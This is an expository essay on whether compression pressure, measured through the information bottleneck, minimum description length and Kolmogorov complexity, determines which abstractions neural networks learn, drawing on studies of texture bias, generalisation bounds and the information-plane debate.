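# Does compression pressure determine which abstractions neural networks learn?

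## What compression and abstraction mean, and where compression can act

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. A network that classifies images takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and returns one label out of perhaps a thousand. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the photograph is 150,528 numbers. Naming one label in a thousand takes about ten bits, so the network discards nearly all the information in the photograph. Many researchers hold that a pressure to compress, meaning to use as few bits as possible, determines what the network keeps and what it discards. The idea draws on information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, and on a branch of statistics that treats learning as a search for short descriptions.

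A network that sorts photographs of animals could use the animal's outline, the texture of its skin or the scenery behind it, since cats and elephants usually differ in all three. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested shape against texture with 1,280 altered pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The researchers showed them to people and to convolutional networks (CNNs, then the standard design for images) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while those of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, matched the texture 77.9% of the time. The researchers then trained the same design on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. Its share of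 shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the usual reading of that result. They argue that putting two cues in conflict shows which is more salient, but that a network may still rely heavily on the other. They therefore removed one cue at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture. When they shuffled small patches of the image, which destroys local shape, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A newer training recipe raised the network's score on the shuffled images to 62%. Medical-imaging networks depended more on colour, and remote-sensing networks more on texture.

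Networks also use backgrounds to recognise objects. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) erased the object from each photograph and filled in the gap. Six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. In all 35 models they tested, accuracy fell as they pasted objects onto less and less related backgrounds. Networks evidently use all these cues, in proportions that vary with the training images and the training recipe, so knowing that a network can recognise cats doesn't tell us which abstraction it has learned.

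### Summaries and what they cost in bits

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some distinctions among inputs and drops the rest. The word "bird", for example, covers thousands of species without distinguishing among them. In a network, abstractions appear in the representations, which are the patterns of internal activity it produces for its inputs. If two photographs produce the same pattern at some layer, nothing after that layer can depend on the difference between them.

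Write X for the input and Z for the representation. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the number of bits that knowing Z tells you about X, on average:

I(X;Z) = Σ p(x,z) log₂ [ p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of an input and a representation, and it is zero when the two are independent. Information theorists call this quantity the rate of the summary, and a lower rate means more compression.

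Suppose there are eight equally likely objects. Identifying one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Sort them into two groups of four and let Z be the group. Someone who learns the group still needs 2 bits to identify the object among the four that remain, so the summary carries 3 − 2 = 1 bit. There are 35 such splits (70 ways to pick four objects out of eight, halved because picking one group fixes the other), and each carries 1 bit, so a split by size carries as much information as an arbitrary one. This is a general feature of mutual information, which measures how much a summary distinguishes, regardless of what the distinctions are about. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) notes that mutual information does not change under one-to-one relabelling.

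So the rate alone gives no reason to prefer any of the 35. Nor does it give a reason to keep a summary at all, since it can always fall further, down to zero bits when all eight objects share one group. Something has to push back. In rate-distortion theory, Shannon's account of the fewest bits needed to describe something within a given level of error, that something is a distortion measure d(x,z), a rule for how bad it is to confuse one thing with another. The best summary minimises

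I(X;Z) + β · E[d(X,Z)]

where E denotes an average and β sets how many bits it is worth spending to avoid a unit of error. Music and picture files work this way. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, give the examples of MP3, which discards frequencies that people mostly cannot hear, and JPEG, which omits colour variations that they can hardly see. The distortion measure in both cases comes from human senses, and a recording meant for dogs would need a different one.

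Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, saw the weak point here. The distortion measure decides which features survive, yet the theory offers no help in finding it, and to pick one arbitrarily is "an arbitrary feature selection". They proposed to name a second variable Y, the relevance variable, and to require the summary to stay informative about it. The information bottleneck (IB) is the problem of minimising

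I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

At β = 0 the best summary groups all inputs together, and as β grows it keeps finer detail. In their main example, speech, the summary should keep the words if Y is the transcript and the voice if Y is the speaker's identity. A distortion measure then follows from the mathematics. The penalty for assigning input x to summary z is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(y|x) and p(y|z), a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Inputs therefore belong together when they predict the same thing about Y.

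Let four of the eight objects be dangerous, and let danger be the relevance variable. The 35 splits now come apart:

| Dangerous objects in the two groups | Number of splits | Bits about the object, I(X;Z) | Bits about danger, I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 16 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 2 and 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 |

One split keeps the full bit about danger. For any β above 1 it scores 1 − β, and no other summary can score lower, because a summary never holds more bits about danger than about the object, and there is only one bit about danger. For β below 1, keeping information about danger raises the score, so the best policy is to keep nothing. Statisticians call such a grouping a minimal sufficient statistic, the coarsest one that loses nothing about Y. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) explain in *To Compress or Not to Compress* that most real distributions have no exact statistic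 of this kind, which is why the bottleneck allows a trade-off.

But suppose four of the eight are edible, two of them dangerous and two safe. The edible/inedible split is then one of the 18 that carry no information about danger. If edibility is the relevance variable Y instead, the same split is optimal, although its rate is unchanged. Defining Y to match any of the 35 splits makes that split optimal. So the information bottleneck gives a definite answer, but the choice of Y determines that answer. This objection isn't fatal, because training often supplies Y. For an image classifier, Y is the label, and for a language model it is the text that comes next.

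### Short descriptions

The statistical tradition measures something else, namely how long it takes to write down a rule. Its main principle is minimum description length (MDL). In the two-part version that Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, sets out, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, and L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data with its help. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors, which take many bits to describe. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but its coefficients take too many bits. A third-degree curve with small errors gives the shortest total description.

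The data term is uncontroversial. The trouble lies in L(H), since the same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another. The most ambitious answer is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language U, that produces an object:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

A string of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001 has a one-line program, while a string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language shifts K, the length of the shortest program, by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, so the choice of language hardly matters for long enough data. Grünwald warns that it can matter a great deal for small data. No program can compute K in general. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the definition assumes unlimited computing time. The output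 of a good pseudorandom number generator has a short program, yet it looks like noise to any learner with a realistic amount of computing time.

Description length can break the tie among the 35 splits that have the same rate, and it needs no relevance variable. A code that treats all the splits alike uses log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits, to name any of them. A code with a short word for size uses fewer bits for the large-versus-small split but must use more for some other splits, so the preference comes from the code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) makes the corresponding point about transformers, the design behind current language models. In its account, the prior over the weights determines the description length and therefore the inductive bias, which is the learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others.

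For neural networks the obvious code, which lists every weight, is hopeless. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, worked this out for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training examples. Sending all the labels with no model at all takes 199 kilobits. Sending a trained network's weights at 32 bits apiece takes more than 8.6 megabits before the first label has gone out. They got round the problem with a prequential code, which never transmits the weights. Sender and receiver both hold the images and the same untrained network, and they agree on a training procedure. The sender encodes a first batch of labels using the untrained network's predictions. Both sides train on that batch, the sender encodes the next batch with the improved network, and so on to the end. The total is

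L_preq = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, network trained on the earlier examples)

For MNIST it came to 4.10 kilobits, about a fiftieth of the cost without a model.

One can estimate the network's share of the total code length by subtracting the bits needed to encode the labels with the final network. The remainder is the area under the learning curve above its final level, so by this measure a function is simple if the network learns it from few examples. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this remainder the regret. They point out that the code encodes only labels, not weights, so interpreting the regret as the model's share had been only an intuition. They proved that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights.

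The measure depends on the learner, because it does not count the description of the architecture, starting weights and optimiser, which sender and receiver already share. This helps when predicting what a particular network will learn, but is a weakness when comparing networks with people, since one may need thousands of examples to learn a function that the other learns from a handful.

### Three places where compression can act

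A claim that a network compresses may be about its representations, where compression is measured by I(X;Z), the number of bits kept about an input. It may instead be about the learned function or the weights that implement it, where compression is measured by L(H) or by the regret. *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019) distinguishes the weights, which represent past data, from the activations, which represent future inputs.

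A function can have a highly compressed representation but a long description, or the reverse. A lookup table that stores the label of every training photograph has a tiny representation, just the label, but an enormous description. A function that copies its input unchanged has a very short description, but its representation keeps everything. Yang and colleagues cite a construction by Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues that resembles the lookup table, an encoder that memorises its training set and still looks compressed by the classical bottleneck measure. They write that research on the two kinds of compression developed separately, leaving it unclear whether they were one property or "distinct phenomena that share a name". The two are mathematically linked, since Achille and colleagues derived a bound on information in the activations from information in the weights, but the bound does not hold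 in the other direction.

Suppose every water bird in a training set is photographed on water and every land bird on land. A summary based on the bird and one based on the background sort the training photographs into the same two groups, so they have the same I(X;Z) and the same I(Z;Y). They differ only on photographs the training set lacks, such as a duck in a wood. No measure of how much information the summaries keep about the training images can distinguish them. They can still differ in the length of the function that computes them, if detecting a patch of blue takes a shorter function than detecting the shape of a bill.

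Compression can also act on a shared vocabulary. Suppose two people must warn each other about the eight objects, using one word at a time. A single word for all eight carries no information, two words for two equal groups carry 1 bit, and eight words carry 3 bits. The formula is the same as for a representation, with words in place of Z, but the pressure is different. Speakers have to learn and remember the words, and a mistake harms a listener who has their own purposes. Findings about human vocabularies are therefore evidence about which categories suit people's needs and memories. They apply to a network only to the extent that its training imposes similar pressures, or that it learns from text in which people have already sorted things into categories.

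### Compressing, generalising and selecting

Arguments about compression in neural networks tend to conflate three claims. One is that networks compress. Conklin and colleagues report this for the representations of large language models, where information about the input first grows during training and then slowly shrinks towards the information bottleneck's theoretical limit. Blier and Ollivier's digit results are also evidence of compression, but there the learned function compresses the labels. A network could compress its representations without compressing the labels, or the reverse.

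A stronger claim is that compression causes good generalisation, that is, accuracy on examples outside the training set. Yang and colleagues found that the regret correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error on two standard sets of small photographs, and they proved that a short description limits that gap. A short description is therefore a good sign that a network will generalise, but these results do not establish that shortness caused the successful networks to succeed. The causal claim is even more contested for representations. Tishby and Zaslavsky built a theory of deep learning on it in 2015, and Goldfeld and Polyanskiy review experiments that count against it.

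Networks might compress, and generalise because they compress, without compression determining which abstractions they learn. One network might classify photographs by shape and another by background, yet both could compress the photographs to the same number of bits and score equally well on new ones from the same source. When Geirhos and colleagues made texture useless for predicting the label, their network switched to shape. We would expect this if the information bottleneck theory is right, but also if networks use whatever predicts the label, regardless of compression, so the result doesn't show that compression caused the switch.

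Compression determines an abstraction in a useful sense only if researchers can predict the abstraction in advance from the compression measure. They have to say what is being compressed, fix the measure along with its distortion rule, relevance variable or code, and work out which candidate scores best on it before looking at what a trained network does. The order matters because, as with the 35 splits, someone can find a relevance variable under which any abstraction a network learns is optimal, so an explanation fitted afterwards does not rule out any abstraction.

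In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested whether compression predicts when networks switch from one feature to another as the dataset grows. Under two-part MDL, a rule's total description length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to encode the training labels given its predictions. Suppose a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and 0.3 bits per photograph to encode the labels, while a shape rule takes 1,000 bits and 0.1 bits per photograph. The background rule has the shorter total up to 900 / 0.2 = 4,500 photographs, and the shape rule has the shorter total beyond that. Marty and colleagues estimated the real description lengths by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They then calculated the dataset size at which the rule with the shortest total should change,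 and compared it with the size at which networks trained on the full data switched features. The predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976.

That agreement is about as close as any in this field, and it shows that asking for predictions in advance is reasonable. But the setting made prediction easier. The experimenters had added colours and watermarks to images of handwritten digits, so they already knew which features a network could use, and the compression measure only had to rank them. Nobody has a comparable list for ordinary photographs, where even whether networks seemed to prefer shape or texture depended on how Geirhos, Burgert and their colleagues separated the two.

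## What the mathematics of compression proves about learned representations

If compression pressure determines which abstractions a network learns, a theorem should identify the best one. The information bottleneck has such a theorem for the case where the summary Z must keep all the input's information about the relevance variable Y. The best summary is then the minimal sufficient statistic, which groups two inputs together exactly when they give the same probabilities for Y. Merging two of these groups would lose information about Y, and splitting one would use more bits without adding information about Y.

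The groups depend on Y. In the example of the eight objects, if Y is danger and edibility together instead of danger alone, the best summary has four groups of two and takes 2 bits instead of 1. For a language model, Y is the text that comes next, but that can still mean either the next word or the whole continuation. If Y is only the next word, two stories belong in one group whenever that word has the same probabilities after both, but if Y is the whole continuation, they need separate groups whenever their endings differ.

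Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, use a standard identity to split the rate in two:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

The last term is the number of superfluous bits, meaning bits Z keeps about the input that are irrelevant to Y. If only danger matters, one of the two bits in the four-group summary is superfluous.

Even once Y is fixed, the optimum determines only how inputs are grouped, and a network can encode the same grouping in many ways. For example, a layer could encode the four groups with two neurons, the first on for dangerous objects and the second on for edible ones. If the second neuron stayed the same but the first turned on only when an object was dangerous or edible but not both, the two neurons would still determine the original pair, so no information would be lost. The same holds for any invertible function g. Processing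 Z can never add information about Y, so I(g(Z);Y) is at most I(Z;Y), and undoing g gives the reverse inequality, so the two are equal. The same argument shows that I(X;g(Z)) equals I(X;Z).

Both codes therefore get the same bottleneck score for every β. But in the first code one neuron marks danger, while in the scrambled code neither neuron alone carries any information about danger, and no threshold on a weighted sum of the two recovers it. If trained networks do tend to have readable codes like the first, something other than the bottleneck objective must be the cause, perhaps later layers that can perform only simple operations on Z.

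### Few bits and accuracy on new examples

The case for compressing representations rests on a simple idea. When a summary has few groups, each group contains many training examples, so the network can estimate the right label for each group reliably. In 2019 Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured a formula for this. With n training examples, and with probability 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √[ (2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n ]

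where the gap is the error rate on new examples minus the error rate in training. Removing one bit from the representation would halve the exponential term.

*Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) proves a weaker version for features fixed in advance. The number of examples that guarantees a gap below ε grows roughly as 2^(6H/ε), where H is the entropy of the features in bits. Because ε is in the exponent's denominator, this number grows exponentially as ε shrinks. The paper also shows that some distributions with only two bits of entropy can need as many as 2^100 examples to get the error down to 1%, because a huge number of rare inputs can share the last 1% of the probability while adding little to the entropy.

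The guarantee fails when the network learns its features from the same data. Suppose the lookup table has labels 0 and 1 and outputs 0 for any photograph it has not stored. Its representation never holds more than one bit. It makes no training errors, but if half of all photographs have the label 1, it is wrong on about half of the new ones. With 10,000 training photographs and 95% confidence, the conjectured formula limits the gap between training and test error to under 2 percentage points, but the true gap is about 50. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues used a memorising encoder of this kind to refute the conjecture. The formula treats the encoder as fixed before the training set is drawn, so it doesn't count the labels stored in the encoder.

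Kawaguchi and colleagues repaired the bound by counting them. Write φ for the encoder and S for the training set. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they proved that

gap ≲ √[ (I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / n ]

The new term, I(φ;S), is the number of bits that the encoder retains about its training set. An encoder that has memorised n unpredictable binary labels retains at least n bits, so the fraction never falls below 1 and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. If the encoder was trained on a different dataset and stays frozen, the term is zero and only the superfluous bits count. These bits now enter linearly, whereas they entered the conjectured bound exponentially. Another version of the bound, for the network's final output, drops the representation term and leaves only the information that the whole network retains about its training data. Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore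 describe controlling the bottleneck as one way to generalise, but not a necessary one.

In October 2026 Yang and colleagues connected the encoder term to description length:

I(φ;S) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(weights) ≤ average code length of the weights

An encoder cannot hold more information about the data than its own entropy. The weights determine the encoder, so their entropy is at least as large. Shannon proved that no code for the weights can be shorter on average than their entropy. So a network whose weights have a short description also has a small encoder term, which connects the two traditions of compression. This argument assumes that the weights have finite precision, which is true on any computer.

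Yang and colleagues measure the regret from the learning curve, and it bounds a slightly different description length. This description length assumes the training inputs are known and uses the code that best suits the training procedure, which gives short descriptions to weights that the procedure often produces. A network can therefore count as simple because it is typical of its training, whether it has learned shapes or backgrounds. The proof also requires that the network fit its training labels well and that its weights not almost uniquely identify those labels. Nobody can check this condition directly on a real network, so Yang and colleagues tested the prediction that follows from it.

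They trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay and dropout. They then compared the regret with estimates that Kawaguchi and colleagues had published for a matching set of networks. The table gives each measure's correlation with the gap in error rate.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear (Pearson) correlation |
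|---|---|---|
| Bits in the representation, I(X;Z), averaged over layers | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Bits the weights retain about the training set | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Superfluous bits plus encoder term, at the best layer | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Regret | 0.88 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-100, the Pearson correlation across 99 networks was 0.9 or higher. Three of those networks failed to learn even their training data and had a negative regret, which cannot bound any description length. Yang and colleagues attribute the second measure's poor performance to the difficulty of estimating information in so many weights, so that result may not count against the theory. The settings that varied between networks could have changed both the regret and the gap without either affecting the other.

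The guarantee that Yang and colleagues derive from the regret is much weaker than the correlations. Their code depends on which examples landed in the training set, so the proof must also count the bits needed to describe the split into m training and n test examples. If exactly n answers in a fixed set are wrong, a random split puts all n errors in the test set with probability one in C(m+n, n), the number of possible splits. The bound excludes only outcomes rarer than that, so it can never rule out that a network with no training errors gets every test answer wrong. The theorem of Kawaguchi and colleagues and older bounds that use a code chosen before the split provide firmer theoretical support.

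None of these bounds depends on which distinctions a network draws. The bill rule and the water rule get the same bound if they keep the same number of bits about their inputs and their training sets. The theorems also assume that new photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so they don't cover the duck in a wood.

### Small weights and short programs

A result that ranked functions by their simplicity would come closer to picking an abstraction. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers one based on weight decay, a standard part of training that pushes weights towards zero. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), Musat proved that

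min ( ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ) ∼ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The left side is the sum of the sizes of the weights θ, each measured in units of δ, the smallest allowed non-zero weight, and raised to a power p of at least 1. The minimum runs over all networks of a certain kind that compute f. The sign ∼ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A program can describe a network with N non-zero weights by listing their positions. After pruning unused neurons, each position takes about log₂ N bits, so the program is about N log₂ N bits long. In the other direction, a network can store a program of about that length in the positions of N non-zero weights in a large, mostly empty grid, and a fixed part of the network can then run it.

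Convergence to the limit is slow. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives a minimum of about 50,000 of the smallest weights, while the grid in Musat's proof needs about 375,000 just to store the program. Other constructions might need fewer, but the theorem gives no exact conversion from program length to number of weights at realistic sizes.

The theorem also has demanding assumptions. The networks are looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly to a growing workspace and can therefore run any program. The theorem does not cover an ordinary image classifier, which passes each photograph through its layers once. Every weight must be a multiple of δ within a fixed range. The minimum is taken over networks of every width, and the network that attains it must match f exactly on every possible input.

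Musat's second theorem covers training on only a sample of inputs, as happens in practice. If the strength of weight decay increases with the complexity of the task in the right proportion, the best possible solution compresses the data about as well as the best two-part code. But both theorems concern the exact optimum, and neither establishes whether gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, gets close to it.

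Nor does it follow that small random weights produce simple functions. Musat proved that, as looped networks with independently drawn weights grow wider, either almost none of them have a small norm or almost all of them never output anything. (Sampling studies of ordinary networks without loops have been more favourable.)

The theorem holds for any programming language used to define K(f), because changing the language changes K(f) by at most a constant, whose effect on the ratio vanishes as K(f) grows. For short functions, that constant can still matter, so the theorem does not determine which of two such functions has the shorter program.

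### Simplicity depends on the language

The limit on what a change of language can do is known as the invariance theorem. For two general-purpose languages U and V and any object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

You can translate a program from V into U by putting an interpreter for V in front of it. The interpreter has the same length for every program, so c doesn't depend on x.

For a single concept, changing the description language can change which rule is shorter. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a background rule takes 100 bits and a shape rule takes 1,000. With an interpreter of c bits, changing the language can change each rule's length by up to c bits, and the difference between them by up to 2c. If the interpreter is 5,000 bits (625 bytes) long, that limit is 10,000 bits, so the shape rule could become shorter despite starting 900 bits longer.

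More data can settle the matter only if one rule predicts the labels better, because its advantage in encoding them then grows with the dataset while c stays fixed. If every water bird in the training set is on water, the two rules encode the labels equally well however many photographs there are, so the comparison depends only on the lengths of the rules. The constant therefore matters most in the cases where a preference for simplicity would have to determine the abstraction.

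Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example in which two functions fit the same data and the simpler one depends on the language used to describe them. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. It returns 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0 for 0, but f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits as well and gives 9 for 0. Choosing the function from the smaller family doesn't settle the matter, because f₁ is one of 361 straight lines and f₂ is one of 361 cubics that share its first two terms. In a language with f₂ as a basic operation, f₁ would need the correction term.

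In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg raises this point against Solomonoff's theory of simplicity, which predicts by averaging over all programs, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Sterkenburg accepts the invariance theorem but notes that it compares two languages fixed in advance. Someone who chooses the languages after seeing a particular sequence can make the difference in its complexity "literally anything". Every predictor also corresponds to some code that gives short descriptions to the outcomes it rates as probable. For any working prediction method, one can therefore choose a language in which it counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's. On this view, calling a neural network such an approximation adds little until someone specifies which code the network corresponds to and which data that code suits.

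Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, apply the criticism to explanations of deep learning. Classical learning theory has a theorem about the simplicity of a whole class of models. If the class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, training error is a good guide to error on new data, however complicated the individual models are. The theorem doesn't cover large networks, because they can fit even random labels perfectly. Newer explanations hold that, among the many functions that fit the data, training tends to select simple ones. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to accuracy on new data in the way that the classical theorem does for classes. Counting parameters is not a substitute, because the family of curves sin(αx) has a single parameter, α, but infinite capacity in the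 classical theory.

The three philosophers argue that bounds based on description length are not counterexamples, because such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be short in a code chosen beforehand. The mathematics holds for every code, so choosing a good one means making an assumption about the problem. This seems right, and it means that the bounds, though still useful, can't by themselves explain why networks find short descriptions of photographs, or why a description that is short for a network should match a human concept.

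The best reply is that the assumption holds in the real world. Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real datasets and neural networks share a kind of low-complexity structure, so functions that are useful for real data tend to be short in the network's language. An arbitrary language could make f₂ simpler than f₁, but a network's architecture, starting weights and optimiser fix its language, and experiments by Marty and colleagues suggest that researchers can measure lengths in it.

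Ebtekar and colleagues agree that there is shared structure, but propose measuring simplicity relative to everything a learner already has access to, including any programming languages and data. For example, the title *Hamlet* is enough to specify the play's whole text to a reader who knows it by heart. They proved that if another predictor does much better than Solomonoff induction that has this access, the other predictor's code must contain information about the data that was not available beforehand. This removes much of the arbitrariness, though the inequality still contains a constant that depends on the reference computer. The result also assumes unlimited computation, and because it concerns the accuracy of predictions, it does not rank two rules that predict the training data equally well.

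How far the shared language extends is an empirical question. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Batterman and Woodward's argument that deep networks do well on photographs because photographs have particular statistical regularities that such networks are good at finding. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who found that a standard kind of network has a preference for simplicity that is nearly ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to data in tables. This finding gives some support to the idea that networks and images are well matched, and is evidence against a single notion of simplicity that suits every kind of data.

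Abstractions that match the data may also differ from the ones people use. The texture of an elephant's skin is a real regularity in photographs, and a network can have a short rule for it, while people recognize the animal by its outline. Training on human writing could narrow that difference. In the terms of Ebtekar and colleagues, the information available to a network that has already learned from text includes that text, or its trace in the weights. The category "bird" may then have a short description, as *Hamlet* does, because the network can refer to something it has already stored. A network trained only on photographs would have to build the category from pixels.

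## Measurements of whether networks discard information as they train

The theorems about the bottleneck describe the best possible summary, but ordinary training has no term that rewards compression. It only adjusts the weights so that the network predicts its labels better, and researchers have to measure whether the result comes near the best summary. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that it does, an idea that became the information bottleneck theory of deep learning. Shwartz-Ziv (2022), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, a thesis that Tishby supervised, sets out the argument. Each layer computes its activity from the layer before it, so a later layer cannot recover information that an earlier one has lost. With Z₁, Z₂ and so on for successive layers,

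I(X;Z₁) ≥ I(X;Z₂) ≥ I(X;Z₃) ≥ …

I(Z₁;Y) ≥ I(Z₂;Y) ≥ I(Z₃;Y) ≥ …

Each layer is then a point on the information plane, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical. The best achievable trade-offs form a curve, with one point for each β. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that training should bring the layers close to this curve, with deeper layers nearer the compressed end. If networks generally did this, anyone who knew the joint distribution of inputs and labels could calculate which inputs a layer should merge at each β.

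### Two phases in a small network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested the proposal on a network small enough to examine completely. Its input was 12 binary digits, one for each of 12 points spread over a sphere. The yes-or-no label depended only on properties that don't change when the sphere rotates, so the 4,096 possible patterns fall into 64 groups that the label rule treats alike. Identifying a group takes at most 6 bits, so at least half of the 12 bits of information in a pattern are irrelevant to the label.

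The network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. Its hidden layers used the activation function tanh, which turns a neuron's summed input into an output between −1 and 1. To count bits, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's output fell into. They ran all 4,096 patterns through the network, tallied the combinations of bins in each layer and calculated both coordinates from the tallies. They did this throughout training for 50 networks with different random starting weights.

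In the original experiment, the layers gained information about the label for the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data). Then, over thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second stage the compression phase. It surprised them because they had added nothing to the training to simplify the representations. When the networks trained on 85% of the patterns, the layers ended close to the theoretical curve. When they trained on only 5%, the compression phase also removed information about the label, so compression did not always help.

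Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each adjustment of the weights from a small batch of examples. Early in training, most batches move the weights in a similar direction. Once the error is low, the differences between batches dominate, and the weights drift randomly among values that keep the error low. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this drift leads to weights that retain as little information as possible about the input. In support, they varied the batch size and found that compression began later when the differences between batches began to dominate later.

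All 50 networks followed similar paths and finished near the same points in the plane. As with the 35 splits, nearby points only mean similar numbers of bits, so the networks may still have learned different abstractions.

### Where the fall came from

A network of this kind is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activity. Suppose that a layer gives each of the 4,096 patterns a different activity. Knowing the activity then identifies the pattern, and

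I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) = H(Z) = log₂ 4096 = 12 bits

The term H(Z|X), the uncertainty about the activity given the input, is zero because the network adds no randomness. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that with a strictly increasing activation function such as tanh, practically every choice of weights gives different inputs different activity patterns. This holds even for a layer of two neurons, because the patterns can differ only in distant decimal places. The true mutual information between input and activity is therefore 12 bits throughout training.

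Only the binned value can fall. With 30 bins per neuron, a two-neuron layer has 900 possible combinations, so its binned value cannot exceed 9.8 bits. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with narrower and narrower bins, the curves rose towards 12 bits.

The binned value falls late in training because tanh flattens out for large inputs. If two patterns reach a neuron as summed inputs of 0.2 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.197 and 0.291, which lie in different bins. If the weights then grow tenfold, the sums become 2 and 3, and the outputs become 0.964 and 0.995. Both now lie in the top bin, which covers everything above 0.933. Binning therefore gives the two patterns the same value, although their outputs still differ and a later layer could tell them apart.

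The difficulty is worse for continuous inputs. If X can be any number between 0 and 1 and a neuron outputs half of it, each halving of the bin width adds one bit to the measured information. The bins can be halved indefinitely, so the true value is infinite.

Using thirty bins amounts to a rule that differences smaller than about 0.07 do not count. This rule is effectively a distortion measure, chosen by the experimenters rather than derived from the network. It is reasonable to ignore differences in the ninth decimal place, since they rarely matter to later layers, but doing so changes what the measurement means.

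### Changing the activation function

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more common activation function that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They saw the same contrast in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, where they estimated information by assuming a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise instead of using bins.

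Calculations for a model with a single hidden neuron show why binned information falls with tanh but not with ReLU. As a tanh neuron's weight grows, its binned information first rises, then falls to about 1 bit because nearly all outputs end up in the two end bins. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for half of the inputs, but its other outputs spread over more and more bins, so the information keeps growing.

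Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded to Saxe and colleagues' paper while it was in public review. According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) in *Information Bottleneck*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby accused their critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and produced an example of a ReLU network with both a fitting phase and a compression phase. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression phase with ReLU. Noshad and colleagues later used their own estimator and reported both phases in a ReLU network.

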